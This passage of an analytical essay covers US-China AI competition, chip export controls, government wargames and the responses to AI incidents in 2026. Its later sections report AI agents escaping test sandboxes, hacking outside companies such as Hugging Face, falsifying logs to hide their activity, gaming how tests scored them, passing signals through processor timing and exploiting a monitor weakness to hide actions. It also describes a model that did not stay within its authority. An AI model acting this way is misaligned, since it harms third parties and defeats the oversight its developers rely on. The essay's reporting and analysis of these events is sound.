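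*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) traces scientific phrases in patents filed in China back to research papers, and measures what share came from American, Chinese and other scientists. The growing self-reliance in its title would make it harder to slow China by withholding American research. But China's own research has grown enormously, and its inventors might have come to rely on it more even without American restrictions.

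### The state and the chip machines

The Chinese state has become more involved in making chips than in making AI models. In May 2024, it set up the third phase of its national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). The fund dates from 2014, before the controls, but the controls gave Beijing a much better reason to spend on it.

China's most striking response is an attempt to build its own extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. These print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Without them, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has to use older machines and print the finest layers in several passes, which is slow and expensive. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that Chinese scientists had built a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen.

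The prototype, finished in early 2025, fills nearly a whole factory floor. Asia Times, relaying the Reuters report, says it generates EUV light but has not yet made working chips. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Ground News' *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West* adds that former ASML engineers built the machine and about 100 recent graduates work on copying parts.

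A central government commission oversees the effort, and Huawei coordinates companies and state research institutes with thousands of engineers. According to Gadgetbyte Nepal's *China's Secret Push to Build Its Own EUV Chip Machines*, another summary of the Reuters report, many Huawei engineers on site have limited access to phones and know little about other teams' work. The effort resembles the secret, state-led project that the amplification argument predicts, except that it is building a chipmaking machine rather than a superintelligence.

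The project is also the strongest evidence that denying technology to a rival spurs the rival to develop its own. Reuters describes a six-year push, which would have begun around 2019, so the October 2022 controls can only have accelerated it. Earlier denial may still have been the cause, because American restrictions on Chinese technology had already started by 2019.

A working prototype is still far from mass production. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030. The Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, objects that Western analysts had already underestimated how much inefficiency a state-directed economy will accept to reach a strategic goal. Both could be right, since China might produce chips with its own machines before doing so is profitable.

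### What outsiders can still see

Chinese AI developers have not become very secretive. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish the weights of leading models, so anyone, including the American and British governments, can download and test them. Alibaba keeps some of its newer models closed, but companies often do that to sell access.

China's AI hardware is much harder to track. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into the country through 2025. In one sign of this smuggling, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

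Chinese companies can also rent chips that stay abroad. American rules generally permit this, and Epoch AI excludes these chips from its smuggling estimate. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 to 9 million H100s, which is between about a third and more than four times the AI computing power inside China at the end of 2025.

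Export controls give buyers a reason to hide their chips, which makes it harder for rivals to deter a dangerous project by watching where chips accumulate, as Abecassis proposed.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by months, though the number varies by test. Epoch AI compared open models (those with published weights) with closed ones between January and May 2026. For each day, it found when the frontier had last been statistically indistinguishable from the best open model. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one it was catching up with.

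Open models are a reasonable stand-in for Chinese ones here. Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, for example, scores higher than Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus.

Two government institutes have run their own tests. One is the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), whose July 2026 report *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covered Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did not get as far as another model that was seven months older than it was and had not been at the frontier.

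The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put V4 Pro about eight months behind across five fields. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 Pro looked roughly level with models only two months old. CAISI included some private tests, and V4 Pro did worse on those. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, so private ones probably measure its ability more accurately. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

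| Test | Models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to October 2025 | Best open models, general ability | 3 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open models, general ability | 4 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 |

The gap shows no clear trend. Epoch AI's general estimate rose from three months to four, while UK AISI's estimate for hacking fell from between six and ten months through most of 2025. Because the methods differ so much, the safest reading is that the gap has stayed roughly the same.

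### Why a stable gap does not settle the matter

Critics of the controls could point to this gap and say that they failed. But nobody knows what it would have been without them. If Chinese companies would otherwise have caught up by 2025, a gap of seven months is a considerable success. If they would have been seven months behind anyway, the controls achieved nothing. Money may have held them back too, since China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. (Some of that shortfall could itself come from having too few chips to serve customers.)

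Chips were also smuggled into China despite the controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of China's total computing power. If that total grows 2.5-fold per year, losing a third of it would set China back about five months. Licensed sales and rented chips also gave China computing power. The gap therefore reflects only a partial denial of chips, and cannot be used to measure the effect of a strict one.

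Chinese developers can also train their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, may be an example. It beat GLM-5.2 at hacking, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation explains why it failed on the hardest tasks.

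If distillation is important, the gap partly measures how long copying takes. Chinese models could then stay seven months behind almost regardless of how many chips their developers had, as long as American companies kept releasing their best models. In a fast takeoff, those companies might stop releasing them. Epoch AI notes that leading companies already hold some models back for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If they stopped, Chinese developers would have to make more of the discoveries themselves, and the shortage of chips would matter much more.

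The gap is also a poor guide to how many copies of a model a country can run. Testing a model takes few chips, but using it to automate research could take millions. If two countries had equally good models but one could run seven times as many copies to do research, they would progress at very different speeds.

### Slower now, harder to slow later

The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI development, though nobody can say by how many months. The size of the memory shortage is hard to explain without them, and China's stockpiling and smuggling would make little sense if its own chips were good enough. The controls have also helped make China more self-reliant, although Beijing began pursuing self-reliance before 2022 and might have continued without them.

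The shortage is acute now and may get worse through 2028 as foreign memory runs out, but self-reliance will not help much until about 2030, when Chinese EUV machines might start to produce chips. Epoch AI also expects Huawei's first AI chip with stacked layers of processing circuits in 2030, two years after Nvidia's.

For a takeoff in the late 2020s, this case supports the second and third premises of the damping argument, because a government took away something developers needed and progress probably slowed. But the controls slowed only China, so they also widened the American lead or kept it from shrinking. For a takeoff in the mid-2030s, the same controls might have the opposite effect. By then China might be making its own advanced chips in factories that no foreign supplier can cut off, and a US government that wanted to stop a Chinese project would have fewer options short of sabotage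 or attack.

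## What participants chose in simulated AI crises

No American government has yet had to decide whether to attack a Chinese AI project, so researchers study how such a decision might go by asking officials and analysts to play a government in an invented crisis. RAND runs a large series of these exercises called Infinite Potential. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counted 52 games across nine scenarios in about a year and described their goal as "not prediction but preparedness."

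Each exercise is relevant to the dispute over provoked shocks mainly because it shows whether the shock led players to slow AI down, speed it up, attack a rival or seek cooperation.

### What an exercise can show

Exercises are good at showing what a decision depends on. Players may discover that two options they like exclude each other, or that they can't choose without information that nobody has. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) recommends games for problems like AGI, where analysts do not yet know which factors matter or how they are related.

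An exercise cannot show how often real leaders would make a given choice. If real governments attacked in only 47 percent of such crises, and each run of a game were a fair sample of their behavior, players would still attack in four out of four runs about one time in 20. The runs are also not a fair sample. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, even most wargames that claim to be analytic have too few control runs and don't properly account for errors and biases.

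In an Infinite Potential game, 10 to 16 people usually spend two hours playing the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level members of the US National Security Council who advise the president in a crisis. They need no preparation. A facilitator plays the national security advisor, and experts brief the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The players discuss courses of action that their imaginary staffs have drafted and recommend a response. A second briefing then changes the situation, usually for the worse, and the players discuss it again.

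RAND writes the scenario in advance, so the second briefing does not depend on what the players recommended after the first. These games can therefore show how people respond to a shock, but not whether their response would provoke another one.

### When a rival pulls ahead

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six games that began with a US intelligence report that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claimed to have already reached AGI and asked the government for support.

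The players often wanted to speed up American AI with more investment and looser energy regulations, and they looked for ways to give the laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. But they disagreed about China. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to counter China's progress or accelerate America's, while those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

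Players therefore made opposite recommendations in response to the same news, depending on what they already believed about AGI. This fits Mueller's view that leaders' beliefs matter more than the real rate of progress. The more aggressive responses appealed to players who expected a first-mover advantage, and would have had to bypass the government's usual procedures. A shock may also favor the side whose proposals can be carried out faster, since negotiating with China would probably take longer than relaxing an energy rule.

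In Cyber Surprise, the rival's progress did more direct harm. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about RAND's report, describes six sessions with RAND analysts, outside experts and some former senior security officials. In the scenario, China has built an AI system called LING MAO that finds and fixes software weaknesses. As it comes online, American spies begin to lose their long-standing access to Chinese networks. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American banks, manufacturers and telecommunications companies, and Taiwan suffers crippling disruptions as a typhoon approaches. The evidence suggests that Beijing is responsible but does not prove it.

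According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use the remaining access before it disappeared. Others raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it" because they feared a lasting shift in power. They were willing to risk retaliation even though they had little reliable intelligence about what the Chinese system could do or how far comparable American models had come.

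In this simulation, protection provoked an attack. Repairing software is defensive, but each repair removed an American option, so players who thought they might need that option had a reason to use it immediately. The earlier calculation about protected data centers gives the same result if the attacker is sure enough that the rival's project will become dangerous. But the scenario made that conclusion easier to reach because it combined the loss of access with damaging attacks on the United States. A slower loss of access, without attacks, might have alarmed players much less.

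The players' interest in theft is harder to classify. A successful theft might ease the rivalry by narrowing the gap, but if China discovered the attempt, it would have new reason to guard its next model and retaliate.

### When the culprit is unknown

The four runs of Robot Insurgency in 2025 provide the clearest evidence that a shock can push a government in opposite directions. In the first turn, a cyberattack hits autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is behind them.

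Smith and colleagues found that the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed:

- If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to preempt further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China.
- If an AI agent had escaped human control, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks before it spread.

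A government can't easily mobilize against China around Taiwan while asking it for close technical cooperation. The players knew this and wanted a way to identify an attacker quickly. Uncertainty also made them less patient, and the possibility of more attacks pushed them toward aggressive and preventive measures, even disruptive ones.

In the second turn, set a week later, players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack on their own. The agents were spreading through the world's digital systems and taking control of factories. Players in all four runs then said international cooperation was vital, including with China. They thought it would help to set up a back channel to Beijing before any such crisis.

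This supports the hope that an accident could bring rivals together, but the players received confirmation that no state was to blame, which a real government might not get in time. If the United States had spent that week moving forces toward Taiwan, China might have been less willing to cooperate once the truth came out, or might have suspected that the rogue-agent story was an excuse.

Players did not agree on slowing AI research, even though they faced a shared danger. They wanted to shut down vulnerable robots, vehicles and infrastructure, isolate data centers that the agents might have infected, and attack the agents themselves. Their ideas for a counterattack included electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. In every run, at least some players argued that defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks would require more AI, and they wanted plans to keep developing it during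 an attack. A government could follow all of these recommendations and still have a larger AI program after the crisis, even if it used fewer robots.

Players faced a slower form of the same uncertainty in seven games that RAND ran between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China inflames American anger about lost jobs and unsafe AI, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports that players struggled to tell protest from foreign influence, and cyber intrusion from physical attack, quickly enough to decide how to respond. RAND concluded that ordinary diplomatic, economic and cyber measures might be inadequate against such a campaign. This could lead a government to hesitate or to try something harsher.

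### When AI causes a disaster at home

In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI-made pandemic would lead a government to restrict AI. They ran ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic. Several governments and other groups then race to acquire similar weapons.

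Even in this case, the players disagreed about restricting AI. They had to judge whether to restrict AI models or go after the people and states that might misuse them, how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security, and where the thresholds for deterrence and escalation lay. They most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help against a new virus whether or not AI progress slowed.

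The arms race may have made restricting American models less attractive, because rivals could continue with their own. A scenario with a disaster but no such race would better test whether accidents alone produce a clampdown.

Other RAND games examined economic disruption, which develops more slowly. In 26 games, players from the United States, Europe and Asia worried that AGI would displace workers faster than retraining and unemployment programs could help them. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* reports that the players could not resolve the conflict between adopting AI faster to keep up with China, which could worsen unrest at home, and slowing down, which risked losing economic and geopolitical ground. Public anger can therefore put pressure on a government to slow AI without easing its fear of falling behind.

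*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found that managing the risks required international cooperation, but that negotiations during the simulated crisis were too slow. Governments also had to rely on whatever information the developer chose to share. A government in that position may be unable to order a halt to only the dangerous work, because it doesn't know which work that is.

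### Games in which the other side responds

The game Intelligence Rising is better suited to studying feedback because separate teams play governments and AI companies, and can respond to each other. The teams compete to develop radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total.

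The technology companies usually raced each other. They emphasized safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. American companies typically sided with the United States and Chinese companies with China. The losing bloc then often used military action to stop the winning bloc from deploying its AI. Burdette and Demelash had expected the leading bloc to be more likely to attack.

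The game also produced shocks to the chip supply, sometimes through the use of force over Taiwan. These disruptions slowed AI progress without stopping it, but they made the situation less stable and more dangerous. This is the most direct challenge to the damping argument in any of the exercises. The slowdown and the instability deserve different weight, because how much a chip shortage slows AI depends on the game's rules and the facilitators' rulings, whereas the instability came at least partly from players' choices.

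Theft was among the most common events. Teams stole one another's model weights or algorithmic secrets, and cyberattacks were widespread. This theft may help explain why several teams often reached transformative AI at the same time.

Cooperation was possible but difficult. Governments usually initiated it by nationalizing their companies or forming partnerships with them. Teams sometimes agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety, but deception was common and trust was hard to establish. Even so, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that good outcomes almost always required competitors to coordinate. They came to believe that guaranteeing the autonomy of each government, democratic or not, was critical. Patell and Guest sought a similar guarantee from the United States.

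In these games, state control was the usual way to make companies cooperate, though the amplification argument treats it as a step toward a more dangerous race. It could have either effect, because a government that has taken over its AI companies has more power either to race or to stop. Its choice may depend on whether it believes its rival will stop too.

RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game that addresses preventive attack more directly. RAND uses it to study when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's AI, how their beliefs about AI timelines affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND treats its first results as observations and hypotheses from early plays. A useful next step would be to give otherwise similar groups different forecasts of when AGI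 will arrive and compare how often they attack.

The following table classifies the choices that players made or recommended. A dash means that an option was not among the main findings.

| Exercise | Slow AI | Speed up AI | Attack | Cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | — | Often | Some wanted to counter China's progress | Some, with China |
| Cyber Surprise | — | — | Many wanted to sabotage the Chinese system | — |
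| Robot Insurgency, culprit unknown | Isolate suspect data centers | Some, for cyberdefense | If China was responsible | If terrorists or rogue AI were responsible |
| Robot Insurgency, rogue AI confirmed | Isolate infected data centers | Some, for cyberdefense | Against the AI agents | All four runs, with China |
| Viral Uplift | Disputed | — | Disputed | — |
| Intelligence Rising | Sometimes, by agreement | Usually | Often, by the losing bloc | Difficult, usually led by governments |

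Slowing AI development was not the standard response in any of these exercises. When players saw a rival state as the problem, they tended to race or consider attacking. Cooperation with China was most popular when both countries faced the same nonhuman enemy. Because players seldom volunteered to slow down, the argument that shocks slow a takeoff would have to rely mainly on what a shock destroys or on what rivals fear.

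### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes a similar crisis. China steals the weights of a leading American model, and the US president responds by authorizing cyberattacks on China's main AI company. The attacks do little serious damage, because China has already moved much of its computing power to a protected site cut off from outside networks. Both countries then reposition military forces around Taiwan.

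The theft succeeds in the story because Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected security at American companies to lag behind the abilities of a determined state. The sequence clearly illustrates amplification, but they chose every step of it. They also used wargames to develop the scenario, so its resemblance to the exercises doesn't independently confirm them.

### How the exercises may mislead

Most players in the security games were American, and they often had to imagine what China would do. In a 2024 wargame about Taiwan, Americans playing China faced two versions of the US National Security Council, one human and one AI. They backed down against the human council, which had signaled more willingness to act aggressively. Against the AI council, whose goal was to minimize confrontation, they attacked the islands of Kinmen and Matsu to prepare for an invasion of Taiwan. The National Security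 Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) warns that mirror imaging, in which players assume that an opponent thinks as they do, may have affected this result. Chinese leaders might have interpreted the same restraint differently.

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising noticed that even American players had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other. These players probably found it no easier to portray the Chinese leadership.

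In July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had members of two congressional committees play the US government against an AI agent playing China. CSIS's *Red Kraken* reports that the agent's developers trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Using the agent reduces the need for Americans to guess how China would reason. But it may be too ready to hack, because records of past operations show what Chinese agencies did and contain much less about the operations that Chinese leaders rejected.

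The choice of players may also exaggerate how seriously a government would take AI. Of the 50 participants in Robot Insurgency, 33 were analysts from RAND and other organizations, and only seven were current or former principals. RAND looked for officials whose work involved AI or might be affected by it, and for others who had shown an interest in it. Probably few of the players considered AGI a fantasy, though several members of a real cabinet might. Such officials would be less likely to attack a Chinese project, and perhaps less likely to negotiate about one.

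Short sessions favor options that are easy to describe. If 16 people divide two hours equally, each has seven and a half minutes to speak, minus their share of the time spent on briefings. That is enough time to propose sabotaging the model, but not to work out an inspection agreement. The courses of action that staff prepare also influence what players consider, and RAND changed these slightly between runs of Robot Insurgency. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising said they aimed to raise awareness of catastrophic AI risks, and the game's published findings come from a structured interview with three of them. Their impressions may give more weight to dramatic games than to dull ones.

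Players also don't face the real consequences of their choices, which could bias the results in either direction. They may recommend sabotage more readily because they don't have to fear a Chinese missile, or a deal with Beijing more readily because they don't have to defend it to Congress. In Root's simplest game, both countries choose sabotage because of the payoffs he assigned, while players in an exercise rely on their own, often unstated, ideas of what they could lose.

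These biases weaken conclusions about how often governments would attack more than they weaken conclusions about what an attack would depend on. Players with different backgrounds kept returning to who was responsible, how much time they had and whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. A real government would face the same questions, and its answers would have consequences, as they did for governments that had to respond to AI incidents in 2026.

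## What accidents and alarms did, from nuclear power to the AI incidents of 2026

At least twice before the AI incidents of 2026, a single alarming event changed what the United States did with a technology. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, and the US government began spending far more on research and space. In 1979 a reactor partly melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and American utilities stopped ordering new reactors. Neither event fully explains what followed.

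### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at one of Three Mile Island's two reactors. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Little radiation escaped, and most later studies found no clear effect on the health of people nearby. The accident still frightened the public and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which issued no new operating licenses for about a year and then made utilities change reactors they had already designed or half built. Utilities cancelled dozens of planned reactors and did not order another for almost 30 years.

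But reactor orders had started to decline much earlier. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978, so about 95 percent of the fall in annual orders came before the accident. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Demand for electricity had grown by about 7 percent a year for decades, but much more slowly after the oil crisis of 1973. High interest rates also made it expensive to borrow for a project that could take ten years.

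Nathan Hultman and Jonathan Koomey concluded in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2013 that rising construction costs had already stalled the nuclear industry before the Three Mile Island accident. In a 2016 paper in Energy Policy, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found that costs had climbed steeply even for reactors finished before the accident. Reactors still under construction when it happened generally took longer and cost even more. These reactors are the best evidence of the accident's own effect, because utilities had committed to them beforehand, though weak demand also gave utilities reasons to build slowly.

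The accident at Three Mile Island had less effect abroad. France, which had decided in 1974 to build dozens of reactors, kept building them. Zsuzsanna Csereklyei's 2014 study in Ecological Economics, which covered 31 countries, found that the accident did not reduce construction starts worldwide, but that the much worse one at Chernobyl in 1986 did. Even Chernobyl's effect wore off after ten to thirty years in some groups of countries.

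American nuclear output did not fall either. The country's plants generated more than twice as much electricity in 1990 as in 1979, because utilities finished many of the reactors they had begun in the 1970s. The accident's effect was therefore not visible in output for a decade.

### Sputnik

Sputnik harmed nobody, but the rocket that launched it could have carried a nuclear warhead to an American city. Congress raised the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, from $40 million for 1958 to $134 million for 1959. In 1958 the government also founded the space agency NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA, and began to subsidize the teaching of science and languages. NASA spent less than $150 million in its first budget year and about $5.9 billion in 1966, more than 4 percent of the federal budget.

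Some of this would have happened anyway. The United States had announced its own satellite program in 1955 and was already building long-range missiles. Most of NASA's growth came after President Kennedy proposed a Moon landing in May 1961, a few weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person into orbit. The sudden jump in the science budget is harder to explain without Sputnik.

Alarm about Soviet rockets also intensified the arms race. American politicians warned of a "missile gap," and the United States built missiles quickly, although it turned out that in 1961 the Soviet Union had only a handful that could reach America. Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the following year partly to offset the American lead. This sequence is close to the amplification argument, in that a rival's success caused alarm, which led to a buildup that helped cause a worse crisis.

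Sputnik also made one part of the rivalry safer. It passed over many countries without their governments objecting, so the United States could claim the same freedom for its spy satellites. From 1960, those satellites photographed Soviet territory and helped show that the missile gap did not exist.

### Why the responses differed

An accident at home shows voters that a technology their own country uses can hurt them, so the obvious remedy is to use less of it. When a rival shows that a technology works, the obvious response is to get more of it. A utility that lost confidence in reactors could also burn coal instead, whereas the United States had no substitute for missiles if its enemy had them. The investor Marc Andreessen called the release of DeepSeek's R1 model a Sputnik moment, and few people took it as a reason to build less AI.

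An AI accident could slow AI development in one country and speed it up in another. If an AI system breaks out of a test and into another company's computers, its developer has lost control of it, but the break-in also shows that the system is a capable hacker. People in the developer's country may then want stricter rules, while officials in a rival country may want a system like it. Three Mile Island did not have this mixed effect, because a reactor meltdown does not demonstrate a capability that a rival would want.

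### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, systems that carry out computer tasks on their own. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents broke out of the test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services that OpenAI did not name. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that there were nearly 700 agents and that they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test scored them.

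OpenAI immediately stopped running its leading models in research that let them execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume. It also paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), this pause lasted two weeks and covered the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

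The break-in was only one reason for the pause. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking defined in the company's safety rules. The pause was therefore a response to capability as well as to an accident, and nobody outside the company can say how long it would have paused for either alone. Smaller training runs and product work continued throughout.

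Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's second pause began on September 20, when a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. This time the company stopped testing its most capable models and running them with tools, as well as training them. It then had teams of AI agents attack its defenses. The agents found unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used, and some of them escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* describes an experiment in which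 agents in isolated environments exchanged information through tiny differences in processor timing, without a network connection.

OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1, after an 11-day pause, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI did not announce this until October 23. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, had reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority in internal tests.

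| What stopped | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks in summer | Resumed by mid-August |
| OpenAI's largest planned training run | Until August 28 | Restarted |
| Some Anthropic tests and training environments | Several weeks in summer | Anthropic had Claude Fable 5.2 on the market by November |
| Training, testing and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | Training resumed without internet access |
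| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 |

By December, the leading companies were again training and releasing their best models, but some changes lasted. OpenAI now trains its leading models offline, on stored copies of web pages, and uses additional computing power to monitor them. In August, it estimated that monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20 percent of the work it monitored. If OpenAI monitored everything it ran, the same chips would do about 17 percent less other work. With computing power growing 2.5-fold per year, that would be a lasting setback of about two and a half months, longer than its two training pauses combined. The true figure is smaller because OpenAI monitors only some of its work, but a permanent safety measure can slow a company more than a temporary pause.

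### Whether the response made another accident less likely

The second escape came only 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run. This is evidence against the idea that accidents make further accidents less likely, but it doesn't refute it. The new defenses may have reduced the damage, since the September agent gained limited access to the internet, whereas the July agents broke into several companies. Better monitoring also finds accidents that would once have gone unnoticed. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, but it found these cases by reviewing past activity, so they are little help in judging whether the rate was rising.

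Outsiders have only partly checked the repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and another safety organization, Redwood Research, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

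The sociologist Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* gives a general reason to expect more accidents. Perrow, who had studied Three Mile Island, argued that some systems are so complicated that nobody can foresee how their failures will combine. If the parts are also tightly connected, an error spreads before operators have time to understand it. Adding safety devices cannot make such a system free of accidents. Jackson applies this argument to AI agents, which act quickly and which companies are adding to already complicated systems. He cites a survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which only one in five companies using AI said they had mature rules for governing agents.

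If AI accidents become common but stay fairly small, people may get used to them. Jackson treats them as a running cost that reduces the benefits of AI, and a company can absorb such a cost without giving up the technology. Frequent accidents would then produce fewer clampdowns than rare ones. But Three Mile Island suggests this may not hold, since the accident greatly damaged the nuclear industry's reputation without killing anyone.

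### Pausing only with a lead

Five months before the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause. Its earlier policy promised to stop developing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the version that took effect on February 24, 2026, the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

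If the second-placed company pauses and the first does not, the frontier moves at the same speed and the more careful company loses influence over it. But pausing only while in the lead limits how much safety a pause can provide. A company with a two-month lead that pauses alone will have no lead after two months, so it must resume by then, whether or not it has solved the problem. If every company adopted the same rule, the followers would never pause.

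By this test, hardly anyone could have paused for long in 2026. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were two points apart on Epoch AI's capability index. The frontier has been rising by about 14 points per year, so that gap amounts to less than two months of progress. OpenAI's pauses of two weeks and 11 days would both have fitted within it. Anthropic paused some of its work anyway, which suggests that companies don't decide whether to pause by this rule alone. Whatever its competitors are doing, a company has reasons to stop its models from breaking into strangers' computers, including legal liability and reputation.

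In September, OpenAI promised to respond to any unacceptable safety risk, if necessary by slowing or stopping development of systems it could not make safe enough. The promise depends on risk rather than on the company's lead, but OpenAI decides which risks are unacceptable.

Under a rule like Anthropic's, the leading company might pause to make its AI safe if its lead were long enough. An attack on that company would shorten its lead, so it would no longer meet this condition. An attack on China's projects would not lengthen the lead if the company's closest competitor was also American. For a longer pause, the American companies would have to stop together, or the government would have to make them stop.

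### What governments did

In the last week of September, while OpenAI's second pause was still in force, President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On September 29 he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). According to AP and Forbes, the companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on the subject. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Its measures may catch some accidents earlier, but it does not require any company to slow down.

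The next day, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. An FTC investigation can lead to binding orders, so this one could matter more than the accord. But it is weak evidence that the July accident provoked a clampdown, because Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in.

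The most novel response was diplomatic. At a summit in Washington in late September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents and to hold regular AI talks, which the Americans call the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the talks were to begin by November.

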